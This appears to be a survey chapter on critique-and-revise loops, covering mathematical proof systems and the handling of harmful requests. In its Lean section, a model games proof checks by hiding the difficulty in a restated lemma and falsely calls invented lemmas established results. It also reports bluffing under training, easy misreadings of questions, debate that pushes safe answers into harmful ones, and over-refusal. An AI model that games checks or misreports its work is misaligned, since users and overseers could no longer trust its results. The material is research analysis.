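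Without a vote, the alternatives to revision are to return one draft or to let a judge choose among several (best-of-N). Revision may well beat returning one draft. It is less clear whether it beats best-of-N, because both methods depend on a judge. A model that can't tell which of its essays is best will probably also struggle to say what is wrong with one of them. In Yen and colleagues' experiment on specialist tasks, critiques written without the grading criteria helped no more than fresh attempts did.

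In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 89 command-line tasks, which have no short answer to vote on. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini each had five attempts at every task, made either independently or in succession, with each later attempt building on an analysis of the one before. Without tests, the model picked the best of its independent attempts, while the successive method returned its last attempt. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

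| Method | Solved without tests | Solved with tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |

Independent attempts did better without tests, even though the model had to judge them itself. With tests, successive attempts did better for all three models, because each new attempt could use the result of the last one. Wang and colleagues also report a measure on which independent attempts with tests score 82.0 per cent, against 76.9 for successive attempts. However, the 82.0 is the figure in the table, so it already includes the choice among five attempts. The study matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens.

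Revision also has an advantage on long answers because a first draft is rarely right in every part. If one boiler notice in twenty meets every requirement, and a critique with a revision takes twice as much compute as a draft, revising is better than sampling again once it fixes a faulty notice more than 10 per cent of the time. For a proof that succeeds once in a thousand drafts, the threshold is 0.2 per cent. Best-of-N would need hundreds of drafts to have a good chance of producing one valid proof, and the judge would still have to recognise it.

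## Loops that prove theorems

Proofs suit revision better than most tasks. A first draft of a hard proof is rarely valid, but it may contain a sound idea with a gap that the model can repair. Since 2025, several of the strongest systems for competition and research mathematics have been critique-and-revise loops.

### Five olympiad problems out of six

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks school students for complete proofs on six new problems. MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent competitions, tried best-of-32 on the 2025 problems, with each model writing 32 solutions to a problem and picking one for human graders. GPT-5 scored 38.1 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6 and Grok-4 21.4. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, ran the same three models in a loop that solved five of the six problems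 with each model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro first writes a solution, then gets a second turn to improve it. It needed that turn because it could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call and nearly always ran out before finishing. The same model then acts as a referee, checking the solution step by step and writing a bug report without trying to fix anything. It classifies each problem as either a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. After a critical error, the referee skips the steps that depend on it and checks the others. After a gap, it assumes the conclusion is true and continues, so one report can cover faults throughout the proof.

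An optional step deletes false complaints from the report before the model revises. If the model disagrees with a complaint, it is instructed to rewrite the passage more clearly, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes the referee five times. If serious faults keep appearing, the loop stops and can start again from a new draft.

These results don't isolate the value of the critiques. Huang and Yang ran the procedure "some number of times" per problem and did not match its compute to that of 32 drafts. In the baseline, the model also chose among its own solutions, so the graders may never have seen some of the correct ones. However, an independent test by MathArena supports the size of the gain. It ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code came out. The loop scored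 94.5 per cent, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7 per cent.

None of the three models solved the sixth IMO problem, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left of the uncovered squares or entirely to the right. A tile can lie to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. The rest of the argument depended on the assumption, so the proof could not be fixed without a new idea.

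### How strict the referee should be

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured the drawbacks of judging proofs strictly. Their system uses several versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. During the search, two specially trained versions each judge every proof eight times. The researchers compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs, using a separate jury of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide which proofs were correct.

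| Favourable verdicts needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

Moshkov and colleagues chose the last rule, although it rejects four out of five correct proofs. In a filter with only a few drafts, that would leave most users with nothing. This loop keeps rejected proofs in a pool, revises the best ones, and submits the highest-ranked proof if none ever passes. A wrong rejection therefore mostly prolongs the search, which would end if the system accepted a wrong proof.

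Even unanimous verdicts can be wrong if the judges share a blind spot. The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the strict rule accepted. It gave zero to another, which relied on a false symmetry argument, although three versions of Nemotron had each given that proof full marks all eight times they judged it. At the 2026 IMO, the official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Both the system's own referees and the jury had estimated about 32, because they gave too much credit to two proofs that earned one point each.

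The same study also gives some evidence comparing revision with sampling. One version of the model wrote 128 proofs for each of 30 test problems and had at least one accepted for seven of them. A round of 128 revisions raised that to 12, and by the eighth round it was 23. In a separate test with a looser acceptance rule, doubling the number of first drafts from 128 to 256 raised the count only from 13 to 14. The two tests did not match total tokens, but the difference in gains is large.

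### Aletheia and the open problems of Erdős

Contest problems have short solutions that somebody already knows, but research problems may have neither a short solution nor a known one. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a loop built at Google DeepMind for research problems. Its Generator writes a candidate solution and its Verifier checks it. If the solution needs only minor fixes, a Reviser makes them and returns it to the Verifier. If the flaw is fundamental, the Generator starts again. The severity of the flaw therefore determines whether Aletheia revises a solution or draws a new one, and serves as a rough proxy for the chance that a repair would work.

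The Verifier sees the solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that a model could then recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that training may reward a model for bluffing when it can't solve a problem, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia can also report that it found no solution. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 per cent but got more than 82 per cent of those answers right. Mathematicians may well prefer this to a system that always answers, since experts have to check every proof.

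The Verifier was much less reliable on open problems. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 | 25.0% |
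| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's own checks were wrong. Filtering can be expected to give a result like this when correct drafts are rare. The 50 misread questions are a separate problem. Their proofs were valid, but Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation that is easiest to answer, and its Verifier did not flag the misreadings.

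Of the 13 useful answers, five pointed to solutions already in the literature and four rediscovered published solutions. The remaining four were new, although two answered only part of the question. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself, but one led to a more general result that was.

Aletheia did better with newer base models on First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' research whose solutions were not yet online. In two runs, it answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered. Most of the experts consulted judged four answers correct in the first run and five in the second. Choosing the better answer to each problem gives the headline result of six correct out of ten, though only five of seven experts accepted one of those answers.

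Feng and colleagues also compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which uses the same base model but explores many ideas in parallel. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems with about twice as much compute. That comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved, and Deep Think might have solved others. On a test of 30 olympiad-style problems, which avoids this bias, Aletheia scored 93 per cent, more than Deep Think scored with any amount of compute tested.

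### A continuous author and a fresh referee

Aletheia hides the reasoning from its referee, but an author can still benefit from remembering failed attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which the author keeps one continuous context, so partial progress and dead ends carry over from round to round. Each submission goes to a referee with a fresh context, which is given the written proof and its references but not how the author found it.

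In Rethlas, the author writes a series of lemmas, each with a proof, leading up to the theorem. The referee returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair. The loop accepts the proof only when both lists are empty. Rethlas blocks literature searches in odd-numbered rounds and allows them in even-numbered ones, so the author alternates between working alone and learning from published results.

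Liu compares Rethlas with models working alone on three research problems.

| Problem | Model alone | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof | GPT-5.5 found a correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture in combinatorics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did not finish | GPT-5.6 Sol found a counterexample in about five hours |
| The Manin constant conjecture in number theory | GPT-6 Astra needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra found a correct proof without help, using a stricter referee |

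Liu helped build these systems and selected the examples. "Model alone" means the strongest setting of the model's web interface, so the comparisons do not hold compute equal. They are good evidence that a loop can solve problems a user could not solve through the chat interface, but weak evidence that a loop beats other ways of using the same number of tokens.

Even the 44-minute proof had a small mistake. It needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and Rethlas requires authors to quote every outside result in full. To avoid reproducing the text, the model cited a survey instead, but the survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof used.

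### Splitting a proof into facts

Rethlas keeps the whole argument in one document, which becomes a problem for long proofs. It pursues one approach at a time, because two authors can't safely edit the document at once. The author also rereads all the finished proofs in every round, even when it needs only their statements.

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the document with a graph of facts. A fact is a statement with a proof that a fresh referee has accepted, plus links to any earlier facts it uses. Three to nine workers each run a Rethlas-style loop on one claim at a time. A main agent assigns the work but cannot add facts of its own. If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it and everything that depends on it.

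One test problem concerned matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress, and the referee rejected the results of three Rethlas runs. Danus, with the same kind of workers and referee, solved it in about five days. It produced 3,157 verified facts, in chains up to 54 facts long. The main theorem needed only 499 of them by Liu's count, or 664 by the Danus paper's.

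Splitting the proof lets the system keep what is right and revise only what failed, as in the earlier example with ten requirements. But it also gives the referee more chances to accept something false. If each accepted fact is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, then all 499 are right with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{499}.$$

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that all the facts are right is less than 1 per cent. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, the referee could accept at most about one false fact in 4,700.

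The Danus team reports that false acceptances were very rare on the problems they tried. However, the referee treats published sources as correct, and in one project a source had defined "nilpotent" wrongly. Human experts noticed the resulting gap, and Danus withdrew 23 facts and rebuilt the proof. Errors can also arise when Danus turns correct facts into a paper. In another project, it garbled a key lemma at this stage, and the referee caught the error because Danus also submits the finished paper for checking.

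The best size for a fact depends on the model. Danus workers spent around ten minutes on each fact, while workers in its successor, Pharos, spend one to two hours on harder facts. With GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry in just under 20 hours. It produced 273 facts, but the final proof used only four. Liu prefers Pharos for the strongest models because Danus can limit them.

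### Checking the referee's objections

Longer proofs need a verifier that misses fewer errors, but one that objects to everything is useless. OSVerify divides the work between two agents. A proposer breaks the proof into parts and lists possible errors. A validator then classifies each one separately as not real, minor or substantial. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 had a similar role to the validator.

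As in the earlier discussion of filters, $f$ is the share of wrong proofs accepted and $\tau$ is the share of right proofs accepted. The aim is to minimize $f$ while keeping $\tau$ at 95 per cent or more. The table shows how many wrong proofs each method rejected under that condition with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
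| Vote over 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A zero means the method could meet the condition only by accepting every proof. OSVerify also beat voting at every token budget tested, so extra computation alone does not explain its lead. But each test included only 35 to 50 valid proofs, so the 5 per cent limit allowed just one or two wrong rejections. On First Proof, even the best version accepted more than a third of the wrong proofs.

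With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other reviewers missed. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints by an internal OpenAI model. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft of the Manin constant proof. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

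### Proofs that a computer checks

In the loops described so far, a language model checks the work, and it can miss errors. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A loop that uses Lean has a nearly perfect test for whether a proof establishes the stated theorem, so it can safely stop at the first proof that passes.

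*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework that runs such loops. The model starts with a theorem in Lean and the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean lets "sorry" stand in for any missing argument, but the proof is complete only when no "sorry" remains. The model edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and the model uses any error messages to guide its next edit. If a session ends without a proof, the model adds a comment to the file on what it learned, and the next session starts from there.

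A more elaborate version shared promising attempts between many such loops and could call AlphaProof, a specialist theorem prover. It solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. The basic loop later solved the same nine, but cost more on the harder ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the basic loop only on those nine, so its success rate on all 353 is unknown.

In the failed attempts, the model often moved the whole difficulty into a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left "sorry" as its proof. Telling it not to do this did not help. It also left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results when it had made them up. A language-model referee might have accepted these claims, but Lean counts each one as a missing proof.

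Formal proof was once practical mainly for specialists, but open models now write it well. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service, solved 670 of 672 problems in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam competition, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without special training. Lean's checks took only 9 per cent of the running time, but they can be a bottleneck on particular problems. On one of the nine Erdős problems, every attempt by another Lean loop, *h1* (2026), ran into Lean's time limits.

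Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. On two Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus first proved versions that used the wrong notion of density, and it solved the intended versions only after the researchers corrected the statements. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. Their system translates a theorem into Lean, checks that it compiles, and then has a language model compare its meaning with the original. If either check fails, the system revises the translation. With two different models, Lean accepted 97 and 99 per cent of the final statements, but GPT-6.1 Sol judged only 57 and 62 per cent to be faithful to the original. Checking the meaning therefore still depended on a language model.

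Comparing statements is at least much less work than refereeing a proof. One of Aletheia's new Erdős results led to a paper whose proofs take up 8,513 lines of Lean in *LeanMarathon* (2026). In November 2026, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof, released with a short note, is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Liu. No one could referee that by reading it, but a mathematician can read the final statement and the definitions behind it.

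## Harmful requests: refusing, blocking or rewriting

Whether an answer to a borderline request is helpful or dangerous can depend on who reads it, unlike the validity of a proof. The model usually can't tell which kind of reader is asking.

Someone might ask a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous for a teenager. The question may come from a parent who has just found an open packet, or from someone thinking of taking the tablets. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" keeps the number from both. It also delays the parent and offers the person at risk no support.

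A model might write an answer that includes both the dangerous amount and advice to call a poison centre. An output filter blocks the whole answer, so the user loses the advice along with the number.

A critique-and-revise loop can separate the two. The critique might read: "The draft states the dangerous amount, which a reader at risk could use. Remove it, put the emergency advice first, and add support for that reader." The revision then reads:

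> If someone may have taken more than the label allows, call a poison centre or emergency services now, even if they feel well. Keep the packet so you can say what they took. If you are thinking of harming yourself, please call a crisis line or emergency services, or tell someone near you.

The revised answer serves both readers better than a refusal would. But it still withholds the number from a nurse who needed it, and a less careful revision could have kept the number.

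A safety filter doesn't need the model to produce a safe draft, because it can replace a harmful one with a stock refusal, which gives no help to someone planning harm. Filters lack this advantage in mathematics, where blocking every attempt at a proof leaves the user with nothing useful.

### Training on revised answers

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI partly because its earlier assistants had become evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and after one objectionable question an assistant could go on giving them for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted a model that declines harmful requests but explains its objections. The first stage of their method, on which Self-Refine later built, has six steps:

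1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to draw out harmful content, and writes a draft.
2. A program picks one of 16 written principles at random and asks the model how the draft violates it.
3. The model writes a critique.
4. The model rewrites the draft to remove the harmful content.
5. The revision replaces the draft, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with a newly drawn principle until there are four revisions.
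6. The developers train a fresh model on the prompts and the revisions, leaving out the critiques.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first draft recommends an app. The model then critiques the draft on the grounds that using the neighbour's wifi this way invades their privacy and may be illegal. In its revision, it advises the user against doing so for the same reasons.

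The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. Bai and colleagues fixed this by putting sample critiques and revisions in the prompt. They ran the procedure on 182,831 harmful prompts. People had written about 42,500 of these, and a model had written the rest. The procedure produced about 731,000 revisions, to which the researchers added about 271,000 answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay helpful.

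Because the loop runs only while the developers prepare the training data, users never wait for a critique. Unlike a filter, the training also changes the model's distribution over answers, $p(y \mid x)$, so answers that once appeared only after revision become likely first drafts.

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision from the first to the fourth, helpfulness scores fell, and a score combining the two rose throughout. When the researchers read the texts, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, while the effect of later ones was less obvious. They caution that such scores become less reliable at the high end, so the later gains may be smaller than they look. The scoring models were at least not part of the loop, unlike the judge in Pan and colleagues'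 study of essays, whose scores were inflated.

Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable on these prompts, because a reply that does what the user asked is often the harmful one.

Bai and colleagues also asked the model to revise without writing a critique first. For small models, revisions that followed a critique were more harmless, but for large models the critique made almost no difference. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, wrote critiques that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Its revisions were still generally better than the drafts. Self-Refine also sometimes succeeded despite a faulty critique. When the fault is as plain as it was in most of these drafts, an instruction to remove anything harmful may be enough. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, and thought they might help with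 subtler harms.

Training on revisions was not enough by itself. Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found the resulting model less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. It was also less helpful than either.

The second stage uses a model's judgments to choose between answers instead of rewriting them. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the less harmful one according to a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues trained a scoring model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting model significantly more harmless than both the first-stage model and the models trained on human feedback, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison favoured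 it somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the feedback used to train the human-feedback models dated from a time when evasive answers were rated well.

With too much training in the second stage, the model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction helped, as did training the scoring model on less extreme verdicts.

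It is unclear how much of this procedure Anthropic still uses. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built them. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also start from a written list, but the company uses that list to train a filter.

### Safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI pursued the same goal without a loop. To show a weakness in training a model either to comply or to refuse, they gave OpenAI's o3 two questions about setting off fireworks that asked for the same technical details in different words. It answered one in full and refused the other, because only the second sounded malicious. Their alternative, safe-completions, is based on assessing the answer instead of the user's apparent intent.

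Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to consult a written policy and choose between a direct answer, a limited answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning gives each answer the reward

$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer has $s = 0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low $h$, so it earns little. A refusal that explains itself and points to something useful can earn much more, because $h$ also counts indirect help. In the paracetamol example, the revised answer would earn more than either the full draft or a bare refusal.

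The formula lets a model trade some safety for helpfulness. An answer with $s = 0.8$ and $h = 1$ earns 0.8, more than a perfectly safe answer with $h = 0.7$. That may be why Yuan and colleagues saw slightly more violations on malicious requests about illegal activity in their controlled experiment. They say these additional violations were probably less severe.

In that experiment, the researchers trained two models the same way except for the safety training. They also compared o3, which learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which learned safe-completions. The second comparison is more realistic but less controlled, because the two models differ in many other ways. For each pair, people compared answers to 2,000 real prompts, many about illegal activity, without knowing which model wrote which answer.

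| Models compared | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe-completions | Judged more helpful: refusal training | Judged more helpful: safe-completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe-completions also reduced the share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the other.

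In a separate test, a model graded responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and safety advice a 2. The human preferences are better evidence that people value the difference.

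When the newer model gave unsafe answers, they tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

Safe-completion training and a rewriting loop both aim to keep the useful part of an answer and drop the dangerous part. But safe-completion training has no separate critique or revision step, and both parts of the reward depend only on the prompt and the final answer. The model reasons before it answers and may well correct itself as it does. The paper compares the method only with refusal training, so it doesn't show whether an explicit loop would do better or worse.

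### Replacing an answer or writing another

A system can also correct a model's decisions to answer or refuse without retraining the model. In *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model first responds as usual. Meanwhile, the system estimates whether the *prompt* calls for a refusal, using simple rules or a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. If the model has answered a request that looks harmful, the system replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. If the model has refused a request that looks harmless, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", the system prompts it again with added safety guidance. The system keeps the first response if it agrees with the estimate or if the estimate is uncertain.

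The system fixes wrongly answered requests more reliably than needless refusals. Let $q$ be the chance that it chooses the right correction. Replacing an answer with a fixed refusal always produces a refusal, so the system fixes a wrongly answered request with probability $q$. It fixes a needless refusal with probability only $\rho q$, where $\rho$ is the chance that the model answers on the second attempt. Because the model may refuse again, some needless refusals remain even with a perfect classifier.

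Chang and colleagues tested three small models on harmful and harmless prompts. These are refusal rates before and after the corrections:

| Model | Harmful, HarmBench | Harmful, Do-Not-Answer | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmless, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68% → 90% | 63% → 86% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% → 98% | 50% → 94% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% → 95% | 55% → 92% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

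Refusals of harmful prompts rose in every case, while the results on harmless prompts were mixed. For Qwen3-4B, the system triggered a second attempt on 42 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts, but the refusal rate fell by only 9 percentage points. Most of the second attempts were probably refusals too.

The gains on Do-Not-Answer are less valuable than they look. Before correction, the three models did not refuse 37 to 50 per cent of the prompts, but two judging models found clearly unsafe help in at most 3 per cent of the answers. Most of the answers that were not refusals were therefore already safe, and may have been the careful replies that safe-completion training rewards. Replacing them with a stock refusal raises the refusal rate but probably makes the system worse for users. On HarmBench, correction did reduce unsafe help, from 29 to 2 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B and from 20 to 7 per cent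 for Qwen2.5-3B.

The second attempt in this system is a new reply to a different prompt rather than a revision, because the model isn't given its earlier refusal. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested revision of refusals on harmful prompts. A program looked for short refusals that offered nothing else, and the model was given its own refusal to rewrite with one safe guideline added. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of replies that both refused and offered something constructive rose from 13 to 90 per cent on one set of harmful prompts and from 13 to 87 per cent on another. Because only bare refusals triggered the rewrite, the method used an average of 1.6 model calls per prompt. Kwon and colleagues don't report how often the rewritten refusals contained harmful detail.

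Asking a model to be careful before it writes can have different drawbacks, such as more refusals of harmless requests and less accurate answers. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that change a model's behaviour without training. In one, the model analyses the user's intention before answering. With Mistral-7B, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 68 to 99 per cent, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 9 to 36 per cent and lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 56 to 30 per cent. The study counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so it could have counted a helpful reply that opens with an apology as a refusal.

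Si and colleagues list iterative rewriting among the methods that act on a model's output, but left it out of their experiments because it was too slow. Their finding that output-level methods reduce usefulness only slightly comes from methods that adjust the choice of each token, so it doesn't apply to rewriting.

### When discussion makes a safe answer unsafe

In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had three different models debate each harmful prompt for three rounds. In the most successful version, another model questioned their assumptions and asked for evidence. The researchers compared these debates with a model revising its own answers alone, with and without written safety principles. They also gave some debaters a memory of lessons from earlier failures. One form of memory turned those lessons into guardrails, rules that reject a matching request before the model answers.

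The table gives the share of answers to HarmBench prompts that a separate model judged unsafe, counted over all rounds. The first group is Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. The second is Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Revising alone, no principles | 32.9% | 37.0% |
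| Debate | 28.8% | 34.7% |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Revising alone, with written principles | 15.4% | 8.3% |
| Debate with a questioner and guardrails | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Asad and colleagues emphasise that debate with memory beats self-critique, but without memory, a single model with written principles did better on HarmBench than any of the debates. This fits the results on RefineBench, where models could fix many more of their faults once they had the criteria. The advantage disappeared on CoSafe, where the harmful request comes up indirectly in a conversation. Self-critique with principles left 8.1 and 11.2 per cent of answers unsafe in the two groups, slightly more than revising without principles. Debate with a questioner left 4.5 and 5.8 per cent unsafe.

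The best method on HarmBench relied on a filter, a set of guardrails that could reject a request in the first round, before there was a draft to revise. The guardrails came from failures on the same kind of prompt, so they probably looked better than they would on unfamiliar requests, although the researchers report that some of what the debaters learned carried over to new data. The researchers also report that debaters with memory rarely refused harmless questions.

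Debate could also make safe answers unsafe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies. As the other participants asked questions and disagreed, these replies grew longer, and some of the added material was harmful. This happened most often when one participant attacked every answer and another supported it. Debate with a questioner caused fewer such changes.

These failures are useful to researchers looking for weaknesses, but they are regressions for anyone who wants to give users a safe answer. The usual danger in a loop is that the reviser gives in to a wrong objection. Here, even a fair request for more detail can make a reply unsafe, because the first reply was safe only because it left that detail out. This is a strong reason to stop a loop that handles harmful requests at the first safe answer. Asad and colleagues found that ending a debate once every answer in a round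 was safe would have saved almost half of the responses.

In the second group, drawing five independent answers per prompt instead of three barely changed the average share of unsafe answers, which went from 42.8 to 42.7 per cent. All five answers were unsafe for 29.7 per cent of the prompts. Best-of-N would have no safe answer to return for those prompts, but a filter could still send a refusal.

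### The case for refusing and blocking

A partial answer can still help someone who intends harm. Kwon and colleagues tested a method that adjusts Llama 3.1's internal state as it writes, pushing it first towards refusing and then towards offering a constructive alternative. The share of replies to harmful prompts that contained an alternative rose from 24.5 to 74.6 per cent. But among those replies, the share that also gave harmful information rose from 8.6 to 18.0 per cent. These figures imply that replies offering an alternative along with harmful information rose from about 2 to 13 per cent of all replies, while those offering an alternative without harmful information rose from about 22 to 61 per cent.

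In one leak, the model refused to provide a harmful program and then offered a simple version as a demonstration. Leaks were more frequent when the researchers removed the initial push towards refusal. The count also depended on which model judged the replies. GPT-4o-mini flagged twice as many leaks as the larger GPT-4o in the same replies from Llama and its variants.

Whether such leaks are acceptable depends on how bad the worst use of the answer would be. Suppose a fraction $m$ of the people asking would misuse a full answer, doing harm $h$ on average, and everyone else would gain a benefit $b$. A rewritten answer keeps a fraction $\beta$ of the benefit and a fraction $\lambda$ of the harm. If a refusal counts as zero, rewriting is better when

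$$(1-m)\,\beta b > m\,\lambda h.$$

For the paracetamol question, rewriting easily passes this test because it keeps the emergency advice and removes the number. Refusing does harm, because it withholds help from someone who may need it immediately.

The result can be very different for weapons. If one person in a million would misuse the answer and the harm would be a hundred million times the ordinary benefit, then $\beta$ has to be more than 100 times $\lambda$. A rewritten answer that keeps half of the benefit must remove more than 99.5 per cent of the harm. These numbers are invented, but when the possible harm is that large, even a skilled reviser may leave too much of it in the answer.

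A model that doesn't recognise a piece of information as dangerous when it writes a response will probably miss it in the critique too, and models tend to judge their own writing generously. Asad and colleagues let models that revised alone use about as many tokens as models that debated. The error rates of the models revising alone often levelled off or fluctuated, and for Llama and Phi they sometimes rose from one revision to the next. The researchers kept their evaluator separate from the debate because participants who share a mistaken belief may be unable to correct one another.

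A separate classifier can catch harmful answers that the main model fails to criticise. If text in the conversation led the model to write a harmful answer, that text is still in its context when it writes the critique, so the critique may fail too. A classifier with its own training examples can also fail, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

Specialised training also seems to make classifiers more accurate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a reasoning model that classifies content by reading a written policy, much as the critic in Constitutional AI reads a principle. According to OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. The reasoning model can also be slow and expensive to run, but developers can change its written policy without collecting new labels.

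These are arguments against letting the model that wrote an answer make the final decision about it when the possible harm is severe. They don't rule out rewriting, because a filter can check a revised answer just as it checks a first draft.

### What developers combine

OpenAI uses safe-completions in all of its GPT-5 models. It has since reported that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, added further protections against misuse, and set up monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised.

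Anthropic passes queries flagged in Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which is another option besides refusing, blocking and rewriting. The user still gets an answer, and the weaker model's abilities limit how much that answer can help someone dangerous. This suits questions where the danger comes from expert help, but it does little for the paracetamol question, since any recent model can give the number.

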